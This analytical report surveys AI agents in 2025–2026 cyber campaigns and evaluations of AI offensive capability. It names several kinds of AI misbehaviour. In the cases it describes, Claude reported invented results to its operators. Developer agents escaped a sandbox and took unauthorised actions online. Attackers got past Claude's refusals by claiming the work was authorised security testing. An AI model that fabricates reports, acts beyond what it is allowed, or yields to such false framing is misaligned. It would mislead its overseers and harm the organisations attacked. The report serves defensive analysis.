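
### What agents do between human decisions

An AI agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. After a failure, it can try another route or rewrite the tool that didn't work. Software called a framework connects the AI model to its tools and keeps track of its progress. Older attack software could also work quickly and on many machines at once, but it followed fixed instructions, so it usually failed when a machine was not set up as its author had expected.

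Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents to shorten nearly every stage of an attack and to let one group pursue thousands of targets. They also think agents could weaken an important advantage for defenders, because agents can use different methods on each target. Every copy of an ordinary self-spreading program uses the same methods, so a single patch or detection rule can stop them all. In 2025 Google documented malware designed to have an AI model rewrite its entire code every hour.

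Agents don't get tired either, so they can spend all night on dull work such as sorting through a stolen database. A person can supervise several of them if each needs only an occasional decision. If an agent works for a minutes and then needs h minutes of a person's attention, one person can keep up to

N = (a + h) ÷ h

agents busy. With three hours of work and ten minutes of attention, that is 19 agents. If the agent's results are so unreliable that the person needs an hour to check them, it is only four. An attacker with unreliable agents therefore can't use many of them at once, however fast they are.

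Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters".

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

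People chose the targets and deceived Claude by telling it the work was defensive security testing. Claude then studied several targets at once, looked for weaknesses and prepared ways to exploit them. People decided whether it should break in, whether it could use stolen passwords to get further into a target's systems, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database and sorting what it found, and a person reviewed the results in 5 to 20 minutes.

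The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. Other groups could therefore copy the approach without developing new malware.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain exactly how it measured this. If the figure is a share of the hours that skilled people would otherwise have spent, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. If it is a share of individual actions, it is much less informative, because the human operators may have done the hardest 10–20% themselves.

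Claude also invented some of its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think this problem is fading quickly, citing improvement in the bug reports that curl receives. Fewer invented results would help attackers, but the improvement in bug reports may not carry over to intrusions. A person or another tool may check a bug report before sending it, whereas an agent may act on its mistake immediately during an intrusion.

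If "a handful" means five, the group broke into about one target in six. Anthropic doesn't say how often the group succeeded without AI, so readers can't calculate how much AI improved its success rate.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for its thin evidence. It names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Researchers also pointed out that the supposedly autonomous campaign still needed a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and might benefit from alarm about AI attacks, but it is unlikely to have made the campaign up, because the report shows its safeguards failing.

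### The July 2026 campaign against Taiwan

More evidence survives from a campaign in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. Its 12 August blog post describing them is the main primary source. Dream didn't name the targeted country, but the *Financial Times*, which it had briefed, identified it as Taiwan. The next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that attackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July.

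According to Dream, up to eight agents worked at once over four days. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that they mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents changed tactics when blocked and spent some sessions searching published research for weaknesses that might apply to their targets. The system also corrected its own mistakes as it worked, according to Dream's account in CyberScoop.

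Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, attributes the confirmed break-ins to familiar mistakes in how the systems handled logins and access to data. None of the break-ins required a zero-day. The agents also searched for unknown flaws but found none they could use on the real systems.

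Dream's post, as CyberScoop quotes it, says the agents were "scanning them all in parallel", meaning that they probed Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and the energy companies for possible ways in. Dream reported no break-in at any of them, and nothing suggests that the agents reached equipment in a power station. Many accounts exaggerate what happened. TechRadar reports that the attack "hit" the agency, and SecurityBrief Asia describes the agents as having moved into the agency and at least seven energy companies.

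Dream's figures for the government systems are plausible but hard to check. The company declined to share its data with Reuters (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The ministry confirmed that agents were used, but news accounts of its statement don't mention that it confirmed the 85 accounts or the 2,500 records.

It's also uncertain who was responsible. The ministry said only that the attacks came from overseas. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), Dream's researchers suspected a link to China because the operators' messages were in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. Hogue-Spears thinks the evidence points to an operator who writes mainland Chinese and has targets that would interest Beijing. The evidence doesn't show that the Chinese government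 ordered the attacks.

Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", and the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas of Semgrep told Reuters that somebody still had to choose the targets and set the objective. Dream also said that building a system that works this well requires careful adjustment, so a novice could not necessarily have repeated the campaign by downloading the same software.

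The attackers used two open-source frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. CyberScoop describes the AI models as open-source too, but such frameworks can also run commercial models. The type of model matters because a company can cut off an attacker who uses its commercial model, but it can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

If the dates are right, the agents finished well before Taiwan's warnings began. The *Financial Times* report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented autonomous AI cyber attack*, dates the four-day attack to the start of July, and Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security started issuing alerts on 20 July.

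### The attacks of autumn 2026

By autumn, attackers were using agent frameworks widely. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous" incidents in the United States, affecting federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change their tactics or the vulnerabilities they use. In February, Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, had predicted "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy" in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

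*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers took under three hours to go from choosing a target to holding powerful accounts on its cloud systems. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another case, in which a criminal's agents captured thousands of login credentials in less than six hours.

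Attackers were already getting faster. In 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited by Axios. This was reported as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. A security team that takes an hour to look at an alert would usually be too late to stop the intruder from spreading. These averages include attacks without AI, so they don't show how much of the increase in speed came from agents.

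*Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a criminal whose agents attacked more than 100 companies. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used a framework with 44 agents against targets in Japan. The Hacker News article draws on research by TrendAI, which distinguishes attacks that agents carry out themselves from those in which AI only assists a person.

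The frameworks seem to help both novices and states. The FBI says that one called Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, and Microsoft has seen Chinese state-backed groups use it. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers may have used another framework, Cairn, to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. If so, there may already be exceptions to CISA's observation that the frameworks don't change which vulnerabilities attackers use.

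Working this fast makes it harder to stay hidden. In November, Google described an attack by Russian-speaking hackers whose tools left conspicuous traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Detection may not matter to a criminal who wants to steal data and leave quickly, but it would matter much more to a group like Volt Typhoon, which kept its access to American infrastructure for years.

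Google called this the first fully automated attack, but Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* had used nearly the same description for the 2025 espionage campaign. Some people call an attack "fully automated" when agents do most of the technical work, and others only when nobody intervenes after setting the objective. An account of an attack is much more informative if it lists the decisions people made.

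### The Toronto experiment

Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions wanted to know whether a small open-weight model could run a self-spreading program that adapts to each machine it reaches. Many people had assumed that such models were too weak to do serious damage, according to U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*.

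*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes tests of an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and gave them common, known vulnerabilities. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, without human direction. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). It also exploited three flaws that became public after its AI model's training had ended.

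The experiment shows that a small model can be good enough, but the percentages don't predict how far such a program would spread through a real company. Real networks may have fewer flaws that are easy to exploit, and their staff may watch for intruders. But Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the program hide, and a criminal would have no reason to leave them out. They also withheld details of how the program works and told the Canadian government about the results.

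### How investigators establish that AI took part

A victim's records show what an intruder did, but usually not whether a person or an AI agent chose to do it. Hogue-Spears says that much of the activity in Taiwan would have looked like an ordinary security scan. Conventional scanners have tested thousands of systems at machine speed for 20 years, so speed alone is weak evidence of AI. How an intruder combines discoveries from several systems can be stronger evidence.

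Files recovered from the attackers can be much better evidence. They may include the instructions people gave the agents, the agents' notes and records of when somebody intervened. But investigators usually get them only when attackers leave them exposed, as they did in the Taiwan case. Counts based on recovered files will therefore miss many of the more careful attackers.

Agents' notes can also be wrong. If an agent invents a successful break-in, as Claude sometimes did in 2025, an investigator who trusts its notes will count an intrusion that never happened. Investigators need the victim's records to confirm that a break-in occurred.

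An attacker who uses AI may still break in without its help. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes a hacker whose AI-led attacks failed because they couldn't get past login checks, and who then broke in manually with conventional methods. The database classifies the case as an AI incident in which harm occurred. Although the hacker did use AI to attack people, the case shouldn't be counted as a successful AI attack.

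Anthropic inferred from its own logs that Claude was working largely by itself, because the group sent thousands of requests, at times several a second. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. These patterns are good evidence that nobody was typing each request, but weaker evidence that Claude was making the important decisions, because an ordinary program could also send requests at that rate in an order that a person had chosen.

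Each developer also sees only what happens on its own service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers can divide their work among several companies' models, as happened in a campaign against Mexican government bodies and a water utility, so no company sees enough to recognise the attack. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has logs of its use.

Suppose 100 campaigns use AI, half of them run entirely on open-weight models, and developers detect 40% of the rest, or 20 campaigns. If developers improve their detection rate to 80%, they will detect 40 campaigns, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. If most attackers then switch to open-weight models, the number detected could fall even if attacks become more common.

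Counting all breaches avoids the problem of identifying which ones involved AI, but the totals can't show what caused an increase. Greig reports that in late November, companies that help victims of cyberattacks told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The spread of agent frameworks could explain much of that increase, but so could the PHP flaws and the year's many other newly published vulnerabilities. In May, Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote that policymakers had almost no empirical evidence of how autonomous attacks were changing the threat. CISA has since confirmed that such attacks are happening in the United States but hasn't published a count.

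AI developers' own agents have sometimes entered outside systems without being told to. OpenAI said, according to TechRadar, that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), AISI found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at its own cyber tests in July, but the agents' attempts to attack real organisations failed.

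## How attackers use AI to reach industrial equipment

An AI agent that has taken control of a utility's office network usually still faces several obstacles before it can stop a pump or open a breaker. In the published cases, AI has helped attackers with only some of them.

### From the office network to a physical effect

The attacker first has to find the operational technology (OT). A utility may have hundreds of servers, and the one that passes readings from the plant to the office can look like any other. The attacker then has to cross into the industrial network, which a well-run utility keeps behind firewalls and separate passwords.

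An attacker who gets that far still has to understand the industrial process. A controller stores its settings as numbers, and an outsider may not know which number sets a pump's speed and which only counts its hours of use. The attacker also has to get past the plant's safety systems and its staff, who may notice an odd reading and take over by hand.

An attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of damage has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an intruder has a 50% chance of finding the OT, a 20% chance of crossing into it, a 10% chance of understanding the process well enough, and a 30% chance of defeating the safety systems and the staff. The overall chance is

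0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

or 0.3%. An AI model that always found the OT would double this to 0.6%. A model that raised the chance of understanding the process from 10% to 50% would increase it fivefold, to 1.5%. AI can therefore make the most difference at the hardest step, where there is the most room for improvement.

Many attackers can skip some of the steps. Some utilities connect controllers directly to the internet, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need to go through the office network. In the example, that raises the chance of success from 0.3% to 3%. Someone who only wants to cause trouble can lock the owner out of a controller without understanding what it controls. Attackers can also halt operations without touching the OT, because owners sometimes shut equipment down after a break-in, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021.

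Good evidence shows that AI has helped attackers find operational technology (OT) and learn about industrial products. In the best-documented attempt to use AI to cross from an office network into OT, the attackers failed. No public case shows AI helping anyone defeat a safety system or deceive a plant's operators.

### The Mexican campaign

That failed attempt was part of a much larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attackers' files and published its findings in February and April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Gambit counted nine agencies. In *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the industrial security company Dragos, which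 helped investigate, counts 11 government organisations and a water utility.

The attackers sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Gambit estimates that Claude generated and carried out about 75% of the remote activity. The attackers passed material from 305 internal servers to GPT, which produced 2,597 reports. They then gave those reports to Claude. Some of the reports listed the internal systems for the human operator to attack next and the stolen passwords to use, a Gambit executive said in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

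Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation. The attackers got around its safeguards in 40 minutes. They presented the work as authorised security research, according to SC Media, much as the espionage group had done in 2025. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

Gambit reported the theft of 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, among other data. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so if the first figure is right, it must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The recovered files are good evidence of how the attackers used AI but weaker evidence of how much they stole. Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it had just announced $61 million in funding.

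Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, who consistently used Spanish. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has discussed the campaign alongside similar activity from June 2026, in which attackers again used several AI models. If the same people were responsible, banning their accounts didn't stop them for long.

### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 the attackers entered the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos to examine this part of the campaign. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and improved the tools. GPT analysed the collected data and organised the results in Spanish.

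Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising it as the attackers learned what worked. Claude also turned a basic program for controlling captured machines into a finished one within two days.

The attackers told Claude to explore a water utility's office network and didn't mention its industrial systems. Claude found a server that connected those systems to the utility's offices and let staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude identified the software's purpose, classed the server as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. Dragos says Claude identified this link within hours of gaining access to the office network.

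A single password protected the server. Claude analyzed the manufacturer's documentation and directed two rounds of automated password guessing. Both failed, and the attackers went back to stealing data. SOCRadar, another security company, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids among the utility's exposed data. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached a control system or could see how the plant was running.

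The attack may have come fairly close to succeeding. If the utility had kept the manufacturer's default password, the attackers might well have guessed it. They would then have had access to a page that let staff control equipment, though they would still have needed to know what to do with it.

Dragos concluded that AI made the attackers faster and supplied knowledge of operational technology (OT) that they seemed to lack, but gave them no new industrial capability. It estimated that Claude did tool development in hours that would traditionally have taken days or weeks. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, since nobody ran the same attack without AI.

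Claude's most important contribution was to point out a target the attackers weren't looking for. Anyone who searched for the name of the server's software could probably have learned what it did within minutes, but these attackers had shown no interest in industrial equipment, so they had no reason to search.

Dragos worries about this because far more attackers specialise in office networks than in OT. Suppose that 1,000 groups break into utilities' office networks in a year, and only 20 of them look for OT and try to enter it. If AI points out the OT to the other 980 and a tenth of them try to enter it, there will be 118 attempts, almost six times as many, even if AI makes none of them more likely to succeed.

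Developing tools faster matters less in an operation that takes years. The attackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 began preparing about 575 days beforehand. If AI had saved them two weeks of programming, they would have finished only about 2% sooner. It could have saved them much more time if it had also helped them learn how the electricity distributors' equipment worked.

Dragos also wrote that it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and that some public discussion had been hype. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends it as a defence against AI-assisted attacks. A more alarming conclusion would help it sell that monitoring, so its assessment is fairly convincing.

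### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency published the warning as *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They said the most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. They also said the defence industry uses the same controllers and could become a target.

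The agencies wrote that attackers were using "AI-generated exploitation scripts". The attackers had AI write these short programs from public information about the controllers, combined them with open-source software that engineers use for legitimate work, and disguised the results as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's data and program.

The agencies described people using AI to write code. They didn't report an AI agent choosing targets or running attacks by itself, as agents largely did in the campaign against Taiwan.

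According to the agencies, AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. They gave no figures and didn't explain how they knew that AI had written the code. The claim is plausible, because AI models are very good at writing short programs for well-documented software. An experienced industrial engineer could already have written the scripts, so AI would most help people without that experience. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, made a similar point in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). He said that AI had made it easier for people who could not have written a script themselves to get a working one from a published vulnerability.

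The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The attackers were refining their methods against particular controller models and reading data to learn how the targeted sites worked. They had also written data to controllers, possibly as a test. The agencies did not name a group or report any physical damage, but they warned that an attacker with this access could interfere with emergency shutdown systems and injure people.

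Proctor called this activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said that the second half takes little effort. That is probably true if the attacker only wants to stop a machine or lock out its owner. The claim is less convincing for an attack meant to damage particular equipment, because the attacker would also have to understand the industrial process and defeat the safety system.

Siemens replied that the warning did not describe any new vulnerabilities in its controllers. In an email quoted in Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, the company said the attackers were using new techniques to exploit possible misconfigurations and insecure operation. The agencies focused more on known vulnerabilities that owners had not patched. Both accounts imply owners could already have closed these routes. The word "crack" in the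 headline suggests the attackers had found a way to defeat the controllers' security, which neither the agencies nor Siemens reported.

Some owners don't know that their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote connection. AI-written scripts can therefore be dangerous even when they use only old flaws and default passwords.

### The attacks on water and power

Attackers disrupted American water systems a few weeks before the Siemens warning. In late July they affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. By early August dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 systems in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in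 July 2026*, though the number disrupted may be much smaller.

Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that the attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which locked some utilities out of their own controllers. Some staff had to run equipment by hand. In some towns, the attacks affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

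Investigators suspected Iran early on, but by late August CISA had not determined who was responsible. On 30 November, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), researched with Siemens, described a long campaign by CyberAv3ngers against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. US agencies have tied the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) attributes the earlier attacks on American water utilities to the same group.

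In 2023 CyberAv3ngers mostly put slogans on operators' screens. The group has since learned to change the programs that run equipment and the values that operators see, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). CISA reported that attackers had also altered safety functions, which weakened alarms and left staff unable to see or control what the equipment was doing.

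The published explanation for these attacks doesn't involve AI. The group spent 18 months renting servers and installing commercial engineering software on them for several makes of controller. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that the group needed neither malware nor a zero-day, because utilities had left the controllers reachable from the internet. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026) describes the attacks as "months in the making".

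ThreatRoundup dates the group's preparations from January 2025 to July 2026, so much of the activity that Unit 42 described came before or during the summer's attacks. Geller presents this activity as a new campaign, but counting it separately may count some of the same operation twice.

A small British power generator was reportedly attacked at about the same time. It was offline for four days in July, and the *Telegraph* blamed Iran-linked hackers, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (Irish Times, 2026) also describes a small-scale generator. *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (Power Technology, 2026) attributes the story to newspaper reports and doesn't name the plant. The story isn't better established because several outlets repeated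 it.

The *Telegraph* reported no effect on the country's wider power supply, so the incident was far smaller than the regional blackouts that make up most of the estimated total risk. Nobody has said publicly which devices the hackers reached. They may have stopped the plant by changing its controllers, or the owner may have shut it down after discovering a break-in. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were responsible for the British and American incidents. Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers targeted British energy organisations is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it.

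Sabin discusses the water attacks, the British shutdown and the Siemens warning together under a headline about AI, but only the Siemens warning contains evidence that attackers used AI. The warning and the water attacks may be connected, since Siemens controllers were also involved in those attacks and the five agencies described their warning as part of a wider threat. But the agencies didn't say that the AI-written scripts caused the disruption at water utilities.

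So far, no case with good evidence of AI use is known to have caused physical disruption, and no published evidence links AI to the attacks that disrupted water and power. Those attackers could still have used it, since asking a chatbot about a controller would leave no trace at the utility. But the attacks didn't require AI, and a group that had put slogans on water utilities' screens in 2023 had plenty of time to learn how to do more.

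### What obscurity still protects

Industrial equipment used to have some protection because few outsiders understood it. Mueller said attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before attacking it. AI can now explain the manuals and write code for the device, so many security experts think owners can no longer rely on obscurity.

The Monterrey and Siemens cases support them for commercial products. Manufacturers publish manuals, engineers share code, and AI models can use both. But much of this protection had disappeared before AI. CyberAv3ngers probably connected to controllers with ordinary engineering software, which manufacturers design to make their products easy to operate. AI may help fairly little if an attacker already has that software and knows how to use it.

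Knowledge of a particular plant is much harder to get than knowledge of the equipment it uses. A manual explains how a controller works, but not which pump it runs at that plant or what happens downstream if the pump stops. Stuxnet's developers seem to have had this kind of knowledge about Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

Attackers can sometimes steal information about how a plant is set up. CyberAv3ngers could copy the project files that show a controller's setup, and a utility's office network may hold drawings and maintenance records. Going through all this used to take an expert a lot of time, which helped protect plants. GPT produced thousands of reports from the stolen Mexican data, so AI may weaken this protection too. In the public cases, however, nobody has used AI to work out from a plant's files how to damage it.

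Even with the files, attackers can't easily check that a plan will work, because they can't copy a city's waterworks to test an exploit as they could copy a program. They can buy the same controller and practise on it, as the people targeting Siemens equipment may have done, but the controller alone doesn't reproduce the pipes, the tanks or the reactions of the staff. Researchers have tested AI agents on simulated industrial systems, but a real plant can differ from a simulation in ways that change the outcome, and each experiment on the real plant gives its staff a chance to notice.

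Safety systems are a strong obstacle only if they are separate from the equipment the attacker controls. Some of the Siemens controllers under threat run safety functions, and attackers have already altered safety functions at exposed sites, apparently without AI. A hazardous plant with an independent safety system should be harder to damage than a small waterworks where one controller does everything.

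People are also still an obstacle to attackers. In 2026, staff kept water flowing by hand. But they first have to know that something is wrong, and an attacker may delay that by changing the values on their screens. A pressure gauge that doesn't depend on the controller can show that the values are false, if somebody checks it.

AI will probably help attackers cause small disruptions at badly protected sites well before it helps them destroy equipment at well-protected ones. A script anyone can get from an AI model may be enough to lock a town out of a controller that is open to the internet. Taking such controllers off the internet would restore the obstacles that these attackers skipped, although many small utilities will need outside help to do it.

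## Tests of what AI can do alone

After a real attack, investigators often have to guess how much of the work AI did. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving an AI agent a task, leaving it alone and recording what it achieves. They mainly use short tasks that each test one skill, and cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to combine many skills into a complete attack.

### Short tasks and cyber ranges

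Many short tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to find hidden text. A computer can check whether it succeeded, so researchers can easily repeat the exercises with many models. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

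An agent could do well on these exercises and still fail at a real intrusion, which may take dozens of steps across many machines. The agent has to keep track of what it has learned, choose which machine to try next and recover when something goes wrong. A cyber range tests all of this at once but takes much longer to build. In spring 2026 AISI had two ranges, too few to calculate a trend, so it used short tasks to measure how fast AI was improving.

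### How researchers calculate a time horizon

A score of 73% depends heavily on which exercises the researchers chose. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it gives the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long human experts take to do it. METR, a research non-profit, uses this method for software engineering, and others have applied it to cyberattacks.

Researchers first establish how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The researchers then run a model on every task and fit a curve to its success rates. METR's method uses a logistic curve, as *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* explains, which can be written as

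P = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H50)^k)

where P is the chance of success, L is the time a human expert needs, H50 is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of L, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.

Researchers find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time by setting P to 0.8 and solving for L. If H50 is three hours and k is 1, that length is 45 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of three hours if a study requires a 50% success rate, but 45 minutes if it requires 80%.

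AISI usually requires a success rate of 80%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach that rate on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in its collection (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The expert time is a measure of difficulty, and the model may take more or less than 16 minutes.

### How fast time horizons are growing

If a horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will have grown from H0 to

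H = H0 × 2^(t ÷ d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over two years, a task length of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours at the first rate and about nine hours at the second.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
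|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 6 hours |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | 54 hours |

AISI doesn't treat the curve as a forecast, and new models soon exceeded it. In spring 2026, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, even the faster trend implied a horizon of only about 40 minutes. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks in AISI's collection that take experts at least eight hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of them.

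These results were too good for AISI to measure the two models' time horizons properly. Researchers need a model to fail some tasks before they can tell where its success rate starts to drop, and AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The models did this well even though AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. At the prices AISI later paid to test GPT-6.2 Astra, that many tokens would cost about $6, and an attacker could easily spend more. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons.

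The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are less certain, especially for the longest tasks, on which AISI had timed only a few experts.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, separately estimated the horizon's doubling time using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon grows 4.3-fold in a year at Lyptus's recent rate and 5.9-fold at AISI's. These estimates are fairly close, even though the two groups used different tasks, but both relied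 on METR's method and would share any weakness in it.

Lyptus reports models' time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. This rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026, with a limit of two million tokens. Raising the limit to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent rate of progress Lyptus measured, models would take about ten months to improve that much. An attacker using last year's model with a large token budget may therefore be about as capable as one using this year's model with a small budget.

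Studies agree much more about how fast time horizons grow than about how long they are. In June 2025 Sean Peters estimated that the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take people six minutes, and that this horizon doubled about every five months. At that rate it would have reached 18 minutes by early 2026, when Lyptus measured three hours. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) listed weaknesses in the earlier work that might explain part of the gap. Each model got only one attempt per task, AI helped estimate many of the human completion times, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

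### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges simulate small, undefended networks that the agent can already access at the start. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an attack on operational technology (OT).

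AISI has tested models from GPT-4o onwards on The Last Ones.

| Model | Most tokens per run | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | None |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 million | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | None (16 steps on average) |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | 6 of 10 |

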